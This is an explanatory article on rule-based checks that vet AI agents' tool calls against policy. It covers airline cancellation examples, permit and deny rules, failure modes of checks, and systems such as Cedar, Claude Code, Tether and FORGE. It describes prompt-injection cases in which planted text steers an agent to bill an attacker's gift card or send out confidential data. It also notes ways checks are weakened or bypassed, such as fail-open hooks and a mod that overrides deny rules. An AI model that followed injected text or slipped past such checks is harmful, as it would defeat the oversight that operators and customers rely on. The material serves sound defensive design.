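# Rule-based legality checks on the actions of autonomous systems, and how they handle unforeseen situations

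## What does a rule-based legality check do?

In a rule-based legality check, a program compares an autonomous system's proposed action with explicit rules before the system carries it out. If the rules permit the action, it goes ahead; otherwise the system gets a refusal. Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools (functions that search a database, send a payment or delete a file), but the same kind of check can apply to a self-driving car's next manoeuvre or a weapon's next target. The idea dates back to at least the 1970s, when operating systems checked whether a user had the right to open a file.

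"Legality" here means permission under a chosen rulebook, which may be a statute, a company's refund policy, or the rules of engagement for soldiers' use of force. An airline that refuses to cancel a cheap ticket is often applying its own policy, which it could relax without breaking any law. A verdict of "permitted" therefore has only as much authority as the rulebook. The program that checks actions applies an encoded version of the rulebook, which can differ from the text. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) turned three customer-service policies into 45 rules for a program that checks agents' tool calls, and they made two of the rules stricter than the written policies. Those two rules stopped 164 calls that passed every other rule.

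### One cancellation from start to finish

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer from a script, while the agent under test works from a realistic written policy and uses tools that read or change a company database. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 2,000 reservations. Some tasks require the agent to change a booking correctly, and others, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes, require it to refuse. The score depends heavily on the final state of the database. The test is useful for studying legality checks because several of its tools execute forbidden calls. The policy includes a warning that the cancellation tool does not check the cancellation rules and that the agent must check them itself.

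Under this policy the agent cannot cancel a reservation if the customer has already flown any part of it. Otherwise it may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

Suppose a customer writes on the afternoon of 15 May to cancel an economy reservation for a trip in June. She has changed her mind, and she says she booked that morning. The agent takes her word for it and calls the cancellation tool with her reservation number as the argument. That call is the *proposal*, which is the action, with its arguments, that the check examines before it runs. The *target* is the thing or person the action affects, here the reservation.

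The *actor* is the person, program or machine whose authority the action rests on. Here the actor is the customer, because any right to cancel this booking comes from her, even though the agent issues the command. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) require that the customer the agent is acting for in such a case be the customer named on the ticket. Their original tool accepted only a ticket number, so they had to add the customer's identity to the call before a program could check this rule.

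A program between the agent and the tool now intercepts the proposal and looks up the reservation. It evaluates *predicates*, conditions that a program can find true or false from recorded facts. *Recorded facts* are the database entries, clock time and log of earlier events that the surrounding system holds independently of the agent's account. In this invented case, the predicates have the following values:

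| Predicate | Recorded fact | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The customer owns the reservation | Her user number is on it | True |
| She has flown no part of it | Both flights are in June | True |
| The booking is under 24 hours old | Created on 10 May at 09:12 | False |
| The airline has cancelled the flight | Both flights are open for sale | False |
| The ticket is business class | Economy | False |
| Insurance covers the reason | No insurance | False |

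The policy requires at least one of the last four to be true, and none is. The program blocks the call, so the reservation stays as it was. Instead of the tool's normal result, the agent receives a refusal explaining that the booking is five days old, in economy and uninsured. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a check on the same airline test that returns its refusals as ordinary tool errors and lets through calls that only read data. The agent can then explain the policy to the customer or offer her another flight on the same route, which the policy allows for economy tickets. If she had bought business class, the tool would have run and she would not have known about the check. Larger rulebooks also have to settle what happens when one rule permits an action and another forbids it.

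Her claim that she had booked that morning had no effect, because the program read the booking's creation date from the database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four checks of this kind, written for the airline test. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one.

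Designers differ over what counts as a recorded fact. Sankar and colleagues treat the agent's call as untrusted data and take a fresh snapshot of the database for each decision. The agent cannot pass their check by claiming that the customer has agreed. The customer would have to confirm the exact action on a separate screen, and each confirmation could be used only once. In their experiments, another model stood in for the screen. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) also exclude the model's own claims, but they accept tool results and what the customer writes in the conversation. Some facts reach a database only as somebody's statement. For example, travel insurance in τ²-bench covers cancellation for health or weather reasons, and the program can record that a customer said she was ill but cannot check whether she is.

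### Why the check stands outside the agent

Most tools already test whether a call is well-formed, such as whether the reservation exists and the date is valid. A well-formed call may still break the rules, depending on who owns the booking, what happened earlier or what the customer has agreed to. Reddy and colleagues call a tool "permissive" if it tests only the form. When an agent sends a permissive tool a forbidden cancellation, the cancellation succeeds without an error and the agent reports that the job is done, so an operator reading the transcript would find nothing to correct. In their runs with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% of the failures were of this silent kind.

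A legality check can be built into the tools that carry out the actions instead of running as a separate program. The retail tools in τ²-bench, for example, reject requests to cancel an order that is no longer pending, so a second check in front of them mostly repeats the work. However, the model that proposed an action should not decide whether it is allowed, because whatever caused a wrong proposal is likely to cause the same error when the model reviews it. For example, a model that has accepted a false, recent booking date will probably answer yes when asked whether the booking is recent.

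The case for a rule-based check is stronger when someone deliberately attacks the agent. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Sankar and colleagues give the example of a shop's agent that reads planted text in a tool's output and tries to bill a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The attacker effectively controls the model's judgement, but the check still blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and she has not confirmed anything.

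### Instructions and model judges

The usual alternative is to write the policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. This takes little effort and often works. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, which put the full policy in the prompt, GPT-4o broke at least one program-enforceable rule in 52% of runs. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20%, with another 10% of runs undecided. Later models have replaced both, and the rate may well have fallen further. A better model makes forbidden cancellations rarer, but a correct check that every cancellation must pass prevents them entirely, which matters most to a company that cannot tolerate even one. Clearer instructions are also unlikely to fix some errors. In the false-date case, for example, the model has the right 24-hour rule but uses the wrong date.

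The same distinction appears in commercial products. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that permission rules are enforced by the software around the model, not by the model itself. Written instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. For instance, a user can let the agent use the command line but block every command that begins with "rm", which deletes files.

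Another option is a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the proposal, and perhaps the whole conversation, and decides whether the policy allows it. This puts the decision outside the agent, but the second model can misread the policy and adds delay. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that calls a model before every change to the database, and found that it lengthened the average simulated conversation by 74%. Their own rule-based check takes microseconds and calls no model.

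Judges may also lack the relevant facts. Sankar and colleagues had a model judge review conversations in which their check had approved every executed call, and it flagged 88 of them. The flagged calls included 18 in which the agent had switched on roaming for a phone. These looked like violations from the dialogue, but the system had a record that the phone was abroad, which made the calls permissible. In other cases the judge was right. Some of its objections concerned requirements that nobody had turned into rules, such as a ban on handing customers to human staff too early, and others exposed confirmations that the system had recorded incorrectly.

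The main argument for keeping judges is that they can apply requirements that no one knows how to write as a predicate. Hong and colleagues reviewed the policies of three agent tests and concluded that programs could enforce 74% of the requirements. The rest concerned things like tone, invented information and common sense. Under the airline policy, for example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers suggest a program that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This check would be precise, but it would also turn away a customer who wrote "I think you owe me something for this". A rule is better when a predicate can capture the requirement faithfully, but a judge may make fewer mistakes when only a crude predicate is available, and a designer can use both.

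### Two principles from 1975

The standard reasoning about where such a check should sit, and what it should do by default, comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each object worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In one of its examples, an airline might let a human reservation agent make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, but not print a flight's passenger list, so that a police request for the list would have to go to the right level of management.

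Of the paper's eight design principles, two are directly relevant to legality checks. One is *complete mediation*, which means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and they were suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering an earlier verdict. Both points apply to the booking agent. If the agent can also reach the database through a general command line, it can bypass even a perfect rule on the cancellation tool. And if the program approves a cancellation at 2:00 and the flight leaves at 2:30, the approval is no longer valid at 3:00.

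The other principle is *fail-safe defaults*, now commonly called default deny, which bases access on permission rather than exclusion. The rules list what the system may do, and it refuses everything else. Suppose the airline adds a tool that transfers a reservation to another passenger, and nobody updates the rules. Under default deny, the first transfer fails, somebody complains and staff add the missing rule. With a list of prohibitions, the transfers go through, possibly for months. The general argument in the 1975 paper is similar. In a large system, the designers will think too little about some objects. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate use, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow improper use, which doesn't show up in normal operation.

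This is persuasive for a booking system, but it depends on the assumptions that refusal is safe and that people report wrongful refusals. Refusal is plausibly safe for a database, but much less so for a car in moving traffic. A customer whom an agent wrongly turns away may give up without reporting it.

### False permissions and false denials

A check gives a *false permission* when it allows an action it should have refused, and a *false denial* when it refuses an action it should have allowed. The fault may be in the rule or in the record. If the rule's author forgets the condition about flights already flown, the program will cancel and refund a business-class trip that is half over. If the airline cancels a flight at noon but doesn't update the database until two, a customer who writes at one o'clock gets a false denial even though the rule is correct.

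Neither error is visible in the program's own log, where a bad rule correctly applied looks the same as a good one. Finding errors requires an outside standard for what the right action was. Reddy and colleagues used the reference solutions that come with τ²-bench, and counted a refusal as false if the reference solution makes the change that the check had blocked. By that standard, their cancellation rule produced no false refusals, while 40 of the 42 refusals from their checked-baggage rule were false.

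## How do permit rules, deny rules and failed checks produce a verdict?

Several rules usually apply to one cancellation, covering who owns the booking, whether the customer has confirmed, how much of the trip she has flown and what kind of ticket she holds. The check has to combine their results into one verdict, even when a result is missing because a record is incomplete or part of the check has crashed. Designers largely agree on how to combine true and false results but disagree on how to treat missing ones. How they treat a missing result affects whether it leads the check to wrongly permit or wrongly deny the cancellation.

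### The admission formula

Sankar and colleagues give a formula that combines three kinds of rule. A *permit rule* authorises a class of actions when its predicate is true. A *requirement* is a condition that must also hold before a permitted action may run. A *deny rule* blocks an action when its predicate is true, even if a permit rule authorises it.

Write $c$ for everything the check can consult, which means the proposed call, the recorded facts and the log of earlier events. Write $P$, $R$ and $F$ for the permit rules, requirements and deny rules that apply to the call. The decision $D$ is then

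$$D(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in P} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r \in R} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

The program allows the action if and only if at least one permit rule holds, every applicable requirement holds, no deny rule holds, and every relevant part of the check runs without error.

Default deny follows from the first term: an "or" over an empty list is false, so an action that no permit rule covers cannot run. Deny rules are optional, because an "and" over an empty list is true. The airline, retail and telecom policies that Sankar and colleagues wrote have no deny rules, only one permit rule for the agent's tools, one rule on the form of the arguments, and a set of requirements. These simple permit rules still stopped 534 calls in their tests, mostly from telecom agents that tried to operate tools on the customer's own phone.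 A second set of policies, for tests of prompt injection, has a deny rule that rejects any operation the application provides no way to approve, such as exporting credentials or erasing audit logs.

When all the facts are known, requirements and deny rules are interchangeable. "The customer must have confirmed" blocks the same calls as "deny if the customer has not confirmed", so an author can pick whichever reads better. The wording matters when nobody knows whether the customer has confirmed.

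### Which rule wins

Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for writing access rules, has a simpler scheme with only permit and deny rules. A request fails if any deny rule applies. Otherwise, it succeeds if at least one permit rule applies and fails if none does. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view a photo. One rule permits her any action on that photo, but another forbids anyone except the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and Jane isn't its owner, so she cannot see it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same order of evaluation for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents.

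When deny rules always override permit rules, each deny rule is easy to understand on its own, because adding a permit rule can't weaken it. The order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict either. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) proves both properties for a monitor that watches what an agent's shell commands do to files and the network.

The drawback is that a broad deny rule leaves no room for exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Code has deny rules, ask rules (which require the user's confirmation) and allow rules (which let a call run without asking). The software checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command that begins with "aws" and allows "aws s3 ls", which lists stored files, the listing command is still blocked. The rules for reading files allow limited exceptions. Within one deny list, a pattern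 that starts with an exclamation mark can exempt files from the patterns above it. For example, a user can block every file ending in ".env" except "sample.env", but the exemption must come after the broader pattern.

Claude Code's rule matching also favours refusal. When the agent joins several shell commands into one line, a deny rule applies if it matches any of them, but the line runs without a prompt only if every command is permitted. Similarly, when a file path is a link to another file, an allow rule must match both the link and the file it points to, whereas a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

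Docker's agent software has the same three kinds of rule but checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a user allows all git commands but also wants to confirm each "git push", which publishes code. Claude Code will ask before each push. Docker's software will run it without asking unless the user narrows or removes the allow rule. A rule list moved from one product to the other may therefore need changes.

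Claude Code users can also install an extension, called a mod, that answers permission checks itself. On a machine without centrally managed settings or a company login, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block.

A system can also put deny rules first without adopting default deny. Tether, for example, allows any action that no rule matches. Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that copies a confidential inventory into a status report. No rule mentions copying, so Tether allows the copy but marks the report as sensitive. When the agent then tries to send the report to an outside site, a rule on uploads blocks it. Allowing unmatched actions is less risky in Tether than it would be for an airline, because Tether translates every command into actions of eleven kinds, and a rule author can decide which of the eleven need a rule. An airline that keeps adding tools to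 its booking system has no such fixed list.

### Rules about earlier events

Some rules depend on earlier events, which the current state of the database may not show. Sankar and colleagues write these rules with three operators over the log.

PREVIOUS is true if a condition held at the event just before this one. For example, a rule could allow a cancellation only if the agent's previous step on that reservation was to look it up. ONCE is true if a matching event happened at any earlier point, such as the customer proving her identity. A rule can use "not ONCE" to limit repetition, for example by allowing an exchange only if the agent has not already sent one for the same order. "p SINCE q" is true if q held at some earlier event and p has held at every event after it. A rule can use SINCE to require that the customer confirmed the cancellation and that nobody has changed the reservation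 since.

An author can restrict each operator to events about one customer, conversation or item. Without that restriction, looking at somebody else's reservation in between would make the PREVIOUS rule fail. Authors can also set a time window. In the policies for the prompt-injection tests, a confirmation is valid for ten minutes.

A tool may respond late or not at all, so a program that enforces a rule against repetition makes its log entry before the tool runs. If the connection then breaks and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, the entry blocks a second attempt. The customer may have to wait for someone to resolve the problem.

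### What the soundness theorem proves

The rules in this system are programs in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Sankar and colleagues wrote a second definition of what a policy means, independent of the program that evaluates it, in linear temporal logic, a standard logic for sequences of events. Its operators "next", "eventually" and "until" normally refer to later events. The researchers order the log with the newest event first, so these operators refer to earlier events instead and become PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE.

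Their soundness theorem states that, for every policy and context, if the program returns "allow", the admission formula holds under this independent definition. They also proved the converse, so the program never refuses a call that the formula allows. The two proofs rule out programming mistakes that ordinary tests can miss, such as a SINCE operator that skips the oldest event in the log. Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof.

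The theorem has practical value only if the recorded facts match the real state of the database, every consequential call passes through the check, and the rules express the policy correctly. The last of these is a substantial assumption here, because an authoring tool based on a language model drafted the rules from the policy text and people corrected them by hand. The proofs cannot reveal a condition that both the tool and the people left out.

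Another gap is that the theorem covers whether a confirmation record exists and is still unused, but not how a conversation became that record. In one case from the experiments, the program correctly applied its rules to a recorded approval that was wrong because it left out the limit the customer had set on her payment.

### Why an error must differ from "false"

The formula's last term, which covers errors, is easy to overlook. A predicate may have no value, for example because the reservation lacks a fare class or because a field contains text where a number should be. A carelessly written program treats such a predicate as "false", which can turn missing data into a permission in two ways.

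Because the formula negates deny rules, a missing fact can keep a deny rule from blocking an action. Suppose a deny rule blocks the cancellation of economy tickets, and the fare class is missing. If "the ticket is economy" counts as false, the deny rule does not apply. If the rule's author had instead required a business-class ticket, the missing fare class would have failed that requirement and blocked the cancellation. The customer's result would therefore depend on a choice of wording that makes no difference when the fare class is known.

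Joining conditions with "or" can make this worse. Suppose a booking meets a requirement for cancellation if any one of these is true: it is under 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is not economy, or insurance covers the reason. If the fare class is missing, "the ticket is economy" again becomes false and "not economy" becomes true. The booking then meets the requirement, even though the recorded facts make the other three conditions false.

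Sankar and colleagues treat "error" as a separate outcome and refuse the call if any relevant part ends in one, so a requirement and the equivalent deny rule both lead to refusal when a fact is missing. Their program also reports errors separately from failed rules, so a developer can see whether the agent violated the policy or the check itself failed.

An "or" can also hide an error until the program reaches the part of the condition that contains it. Many languages, including Cedar, evaluate such a condition from left to right and stop at the first true part. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a guide for people who write these rules, describes a permit rule that allows logins from a company's primary site or, from anywhere, by a special emergency account. The name of the field that identifies the emergency account is misspelt in the rule. Every login from the primary site works because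 the program never reaches the misspelt part, but logging in with the emergency account from elsewhere triggers the error, and the login fails.

### What existing systems do when a rule breaks

Yu and colleagues' NOMOS compiles written policies into two kinds of rule, which treat missing facts differently. A prohibition blocks a tool call while its predicate is true, so it passes silently when the fact is missing. A precondition blocks a call until its predicate is true, so a missing fact blocks the call. For example, NOMOS compiled "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a prohibition, which has no effect if no tool result has yet supplied the cabin class. The compiler favours preconditions for confirmation and authorisation, so that missing facts in those areas lead to a refusal.

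With this design, a precondition that reads an argument its tool does not have always blocks the tool, while a prohibition with the same mistake never blocks it. Yu and colleagues met the problem with prohibitions when they adapted NOMOS to AgentDojo, a public test of prompt-injection attacks. One prohibition checked only an argument called "recipient", so it had no effect on tools whose target argument has a different name. They added a step that replaces that check with a broader predicate, which covers any argument that names a target. In the workplace-chat part of the test, this reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 57% to 14%.

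Claude Code's deny rules have a small version of the same weakness. A user can write a rule that blocks any call in which the agent specifies a model for a helper agent, but Anthropic notes that such a rule does not match a call that leaves the model unspecified.

The four airline checks written by Reddy and colleagues can only reject, so any call that none of them rejects goes ahead. This amounts to a list of deny rules without default deny. The program runs the checks in order and returns the reason from the first that rejects. If a check crashes, the program fails open, meaning that it records the error and lets the call through. The researchers chose this to avoid new false denials caused by bugs in the checks. That is reasonable in an experiment on whether checks help agents finish their tasks, because a crash leaves the agent roughly where it would have been without the checks. It is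 harder to defend for an airline that depends on the checks, since staff would learn of the crash from an error log after the agent had already cancelled a booking.

Cedar instead skips any rule that ends in an error. Its source code has no option to change this, although the developers debated other settings, according to a comment in the code. Cedar skips these rules because, according to its documentation, refusing on every error would also be dangerous. An application might work well with 100 rules and then start refusing every request because somebody added a faulty 101st. Cedar returns the error along with its decision, so developers who prefer strict failure can make their application refuse the request whenever there is an error.

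This argument is convincing for permit rules, because skipping a broken one can only take a permission away. It is weaker for deny rules, because skipping a broken one can let through a request that should be blocked. One Cloud Please describes a policy that permits connections to all of a company's servers but forbids connections to the administration server unless the request comes through the administrators' network. The deny rule checks a field that the software sets to true for requests from that network. For all other requests, the software should set the field to false but omits it instead. The deny rule therefore ends in an error for every request from outside the network, Cedar skips the rule, and the general permit rule lets the request in. If a faulty rule blocked every request instead, users would at least complain within minutes.

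Rule authors can prevent many of these errors. Cedar can check rules against a *schema*, a description of which fields exist and which are optional, and warn about a misspelt name or an optional field that a rule reads without first checking that it is present. The rule in the example could also include that check, or the application could always fill in the field. Authors should do at least one of these. However, a schema can't guarantee that a database will be reachable when the request arrives.

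The program that runs the rules can also fail. Companies can attach their own checking script, called a *hook*, to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that crashes, times out or has a mistyped file path does not stop the action on most events. A working hook can block a tool call by exiting with code 2, or by exiting normally with code 0 and printing a decision to deny the call. Code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, usually lets the action continue. Since version 2.1.295, users can set an option that makes a failed hook block the action. They can test it by leaving the script out and asking the agent to list files, which should then fail. By default on Windows, a failed hook can block a tool call on a machine without Git Bash, an unrelated program, and stop doing so once somebody installs it.

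A system can also ask a person when a check fails. Claude Code does this for shell commands that it cannot fully parse and for any command longer than 10,000 characters. The system then doesn't have to permit or deny an action it couldn't check, at least while somebody is there to answer.

Guaranteeing that a failed check blocks an action is difficult when the tool will run without the check. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) therefore has the tool carry out an action only if it receives a signed approval for exactly that action. If the checking program crashes, it issues no approval and the action does not run. A missing policy or missing context also leads to a refusal or a wait for human approval. In Fatmi's test, all 200 timeouts and emergency stops led to one of these two outcomes.

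### One cancellation under three designs

A small rulebook for the airline's cancellation tool makes the differences easier to compare:

1. Permit rule: the customer owns the reservation.
2. Requirement: she has confirmed this cancellation.
3. Deny rule: she has flown any part of the trip.
4. Deny rule: the ticket is below business class, the booking is at least 24 hours old, the airline has not cancelled the flight, and no insurance covers the reason.

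In the table, strict failure means that the system refuses the cancellation if any rule can't be evaluated. Failing open means that such a rule ends the check and the cancellation runs. Skipping means that the system ignores that rule and decides by the remaining ones, as Cedar does. The last row is the customer from 15 May with her five-day-old economy booking, but her record is now missing the fare class.

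| Facts | Strict failure | Failing open | Skipping broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business class, her own booking, confirmed, nothing flown | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The same, but the booking is another customer's | Refused: no permit rule holds | Refused | Refused |
| As in the first row, but she has not confirmed | Refused by rule 2 | Refused | Refused |
| As in the first row, but she has flown the outbound flight | Refused by rule 3 | Refused | Refused |
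| Her own booking, confirmed, nothing flown, five days old, flight not cancelled, no insurance, fare class missing | Refused: rule 4 has no value | Runs | Runs |

The designs agree when the facts are complete. In the last row, the ticket is really economy, so strict failure gives the right answer and the other two give a false permission. If the ticket had been business class, strict failure would have given a false denial and the other two would have been right. No design can remove this uncertainty, because the correct verdict depends on the missing fare class.

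Failing open and skipping give the same verdict here, but they would give different verdicts if the case or the rules changed slightly. If she had also flown the outbound flight, skipping would leave rule 3 in force and the program would refuse, whereas failing open would cancel a half-used ticket. The verdicts would also differ if the author had replaced rule 4 with four separate permit rules for her own bookings, one for each ground on which the airline allows cancellation. Skipping would then remove only the permit rule for business class, and the program would refuse because none of the other three holds.

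With permit rules of this kind, skipping a rule that fails can work better than refusing the action on any error. If the booking were two hours old, the permit rule for recent bookings would correctly allow the cancellation, whatever the fare class. A check that refuses on any error would turn her away over the fare class, which is irrelevant in this case. Skipping is therefore sensible when the restrictions are conditions inside permit rules, but risky when the policy relies on deny rules.

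Strict failure has a real drawback because it denies some legitimate actions. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, for 72 of the 1,702 calls that the program stopped, the code that supplies the facts failed because it could not handle the precision of a price. In their finance tests, the program stopped 835 orders to trade stock at the market price, because without a stated price it could not determine what the order would do. Some of those orders came from attackers, but an honest customer might place the same kind of order.

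A cancellation is hard to undo once somebody else has bought the seat, so refusing it when a check fails is probably worth the extra refusals, if these reach a member of staff who can correct the record. Failing open, which lets the action proceed when a check fails, is easiest to defend when the tool has its own safeguards, as the retail tools in τ²-bench do. The airline's cancellation tool has none, so if its check failed open, a crash could let a forbidden cancellation through.

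## Which actors, targets and proposals can rules cover?

A program can check the airline's cancellation rules well because the database already holds most of the facts they need, such as who owns the reservation and the class of the ticket. It can easily check, for example, that an agent cancels only the account holder's bookings. Other rules depend on facts that nobody records. With more effort, a program can check that no customer data leaves the company, but it has no reliable way to check that the agent is polite.

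*Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the general pattern for these rules. A rule checks attributes of the subject making the request (the actor), the object it concerns (the target), the action and its arguments (the proposal), and the surrounding conditions. It can cover any of these attributes that a program can look up.

### Actors

The simplest rules about actors concern one person, such as a rule that the customer whose user number is on a reservation may cancel it. Other rules name a role, such as a rule that any supervisor may approve a large refund. In both cases the program must first establish who is acting, which security engineers call *authentication*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from *authorisation*, the decision whether that actor may take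 a particular action. An agent with a valid login may still lack authority for a given request.

The booking agent's login can change any reservation in the database, because the agent has to serve every customer. If the check tested only the login, a customer could persuade the agent to cancel a stranger's flight. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with broad powers uses them for someone who doesn't have them. The airline avoids it by testing the customer's authority instead of the agent's.

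Several parties can limit the same action. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the tools. For example, an airline customer may ask for something the airline forbids, or the airline may offer a tool that the customer has no right to use. A check may therefore have to test two identities at once, for instance by confirming that the customer owns the booking and that the airline has given this agent the cancellation tool.

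The actor's identity and roles, like the facts about the booking, have to come from a source other than the agent, because the agent may repeat text that an attacker planted. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called FORGE that determines them by validating login credentials supplied by the surrounding software, so an agent can't become a supervisor by claiming to be one.

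Text from other sources raises a similar problem, but refusing to use any of it would make the agent useless. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests separating information from authority. If a user asks an agent to send a report to a named colleague, the agent can take her address from a trusted company directory, but nothing in the directory can authorize sending her other documents. An airline's agent can treat a customer's message as good evidence of what the customer wants, but not of what the airline permits.

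When a person hands a task to an agent, the rules must also cover how much authority the agent receives. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes three forms of delegation. Under full delegation, the agent may do anything the person may do. Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, and conditional delegation applies only while a condition holds, such as the data being in the EU. A rule can combine a scope with a condition, and both translate directly into predicates.

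Sankar and colleagues use a narrow form of scoped delegation in their prompt-injection tests. Each *grant* names, among other things, the actor, the resource, the operation, the destination, a maximum amount and a period of validity. Every effect of a call must match a grant exactly, and grants cannot contain wildcards. For example, a shop could use a grant to let an agent refund up to $50 to one customer's original card before six o'clock. Grants are precise, but somebody has to issue a suitable one for every legitimate task, including tasks that change while the agent is working on them.

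Delegation becomes harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. A customer's request might go from the main agent to a helper and then to a payment service. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing login standards can record this chain but do not narrow the authority at each step. A helper that only needs to look up flights may therefore receive the power to cancel them. According to *AI Identity* (2026), each step should reduce the permitted actions. The same paper finds no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain trace a request back to the person who started it.

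Basic questions about agent identity are still open. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper, asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. NIST has since published a summary of the replies, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. For now, a rule about the original customer is reliable mainly where one company runs the whole chain and passes the customer's identity along.

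Authority can also end while work is under way. Zhou and Zhang note that a helper agent may carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a queued message may still be waiting when its approval ends. A program that checks authority only when the customer makes her request would miss both cases, so it has to check again just before the action runs.

### Targets

Most rules about targets test ownership, state or membership of a list. Sankar and colleagues' retail rules use the first two. The order must belong to the customer, and it must be pending if she wants to cancel it or delivered if she wants to return it. In the customer-service tests, 268 of the 1,702 calls that the program stopped concerned something the customer did not own.

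As an example of list-based rules, Palumbo and colleagues set up a file system in which every file has a security level, from unclassified to top secret, and every email recipient has a clearance. One policy lets the agent read only files at or below its own clearance and email only recipients whose clearance is at least as high as its own. The check takes only two look-ups and a comparison, but it is crude because it ignores what an email contains. An agent with top-secret clearance can't send even a harmless memo to a colleague with a lower clearance.

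A target's name may also refer to something different by the time the action runs. "The customer's latest booking" refers to a different booking if she makes another one, and somebody can redirect a file link. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual object before it decides and then confirms that the operation reaches the same object. A rulebook that uses reservation numbers largely avoids the problem, since the number stays with the booking.

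Rules have more trouble with targets that nobody could have listed in advance. A programming agent creates new files as it works, and a research agent finds out which documents it needs only by reading others. A rule can cover names that fit a pattern, such as every file ending in ".env", but it no longer covers the data if the agent saves it under a name that doesn't match.

Tether, the monitor that stopped an agent from uploading a copied inventory, avoids this because its labels stay with the data when it is copied. The user labels some files through patterns and sets a default for the rest. Sistla and colleagues show that the label is kept even if the agent copies the inventory into a temporary file and then into the report. No one had to anticipate the temporary file. Tether can therefore block an upload command that it would have allowed before the copying.

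Labels spread too far, however. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, because it can't track what the script did in between. A file with nothing confidential in it can therefore get a confidential label, and the agent then can't upload it. Sistla and colleagues accept these false denials to avoid missing a real transfer.

### Proposals

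*Overlaying Governance* observes that it is easier to limit which resources an agent can reach than to limit everything it might do. How much easier depends on the form of the agent's proposals.

**Calls with typed arguments.** A *typed* argument has a fixed name and format, such as a reservation number. The cancellation tool takes one argument and has one effect, so its rules only need to cover that effect. For their prompt-injection tests, Sankar and colleagues wrote a contract for each of 199 tools, listing the arguments the tool accepts and what a call would read or change. The rules then check those effects.

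When a contract could not determine what a call would do, the program stopped the call. This happened 5,792 times. Excluding the medical tests, where a separate fault affected most calls, such calls made up 13% of those stopped in attack runs. The largest group, 2,728 calls, were general shell commands. No contract of this kind is possible for them, because one command can start a program that does almost anything. Another 1,143 were trades in the finance tests, and 1,082 were telecom calls, mostly adding or changing records. More work would close some of these gaps, for example by writing a contract for the option-trading tool, which had none.

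**Free-form commands.** The text of a command is a poor guide to its effects, so Tether checks the effects. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back outgoing network traffic. It then translates these effects into its eleven kinds of action and applies the rules. If the rules permit everything, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

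This works as long as Tether can trace the effects. If a command calls a database or a background service, the service does its work outside the disposable layer. Tether can detect and block the call, but it can't trace in detail what the service would do. Either the agent loses access to the service, or the operator accepts that the rules don't cover part of the system.

The same difficulty affects any check that examines tool calls. An action may take place inside a program that the agent has started, while the check examines only the call that started it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts its check in the core of the operating system, where it also covers programs that the agent starts indirectly. However, the operating system handles files, processes and network connections, so a check at that level cannot recognise a customer or a refund.

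**Sequences of actions.** Sometimes each action is acceptable and the combination is not. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains planted instructions, then reads a confidential file, then sends an email outside the company. An agent might have good reason to do any one of these. To catch the combination, FORGE keeps a graph of which events could have influenced which later ones, and applies this rule to each proposed action $a$:

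$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \land \text{Tainted}(a) \land \text{HasSecret}(a)$$

An event is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. "HasSecret" works the same way for sensitive data. Both definitions are recursive, so the labels carry through any number of intermediate steps.

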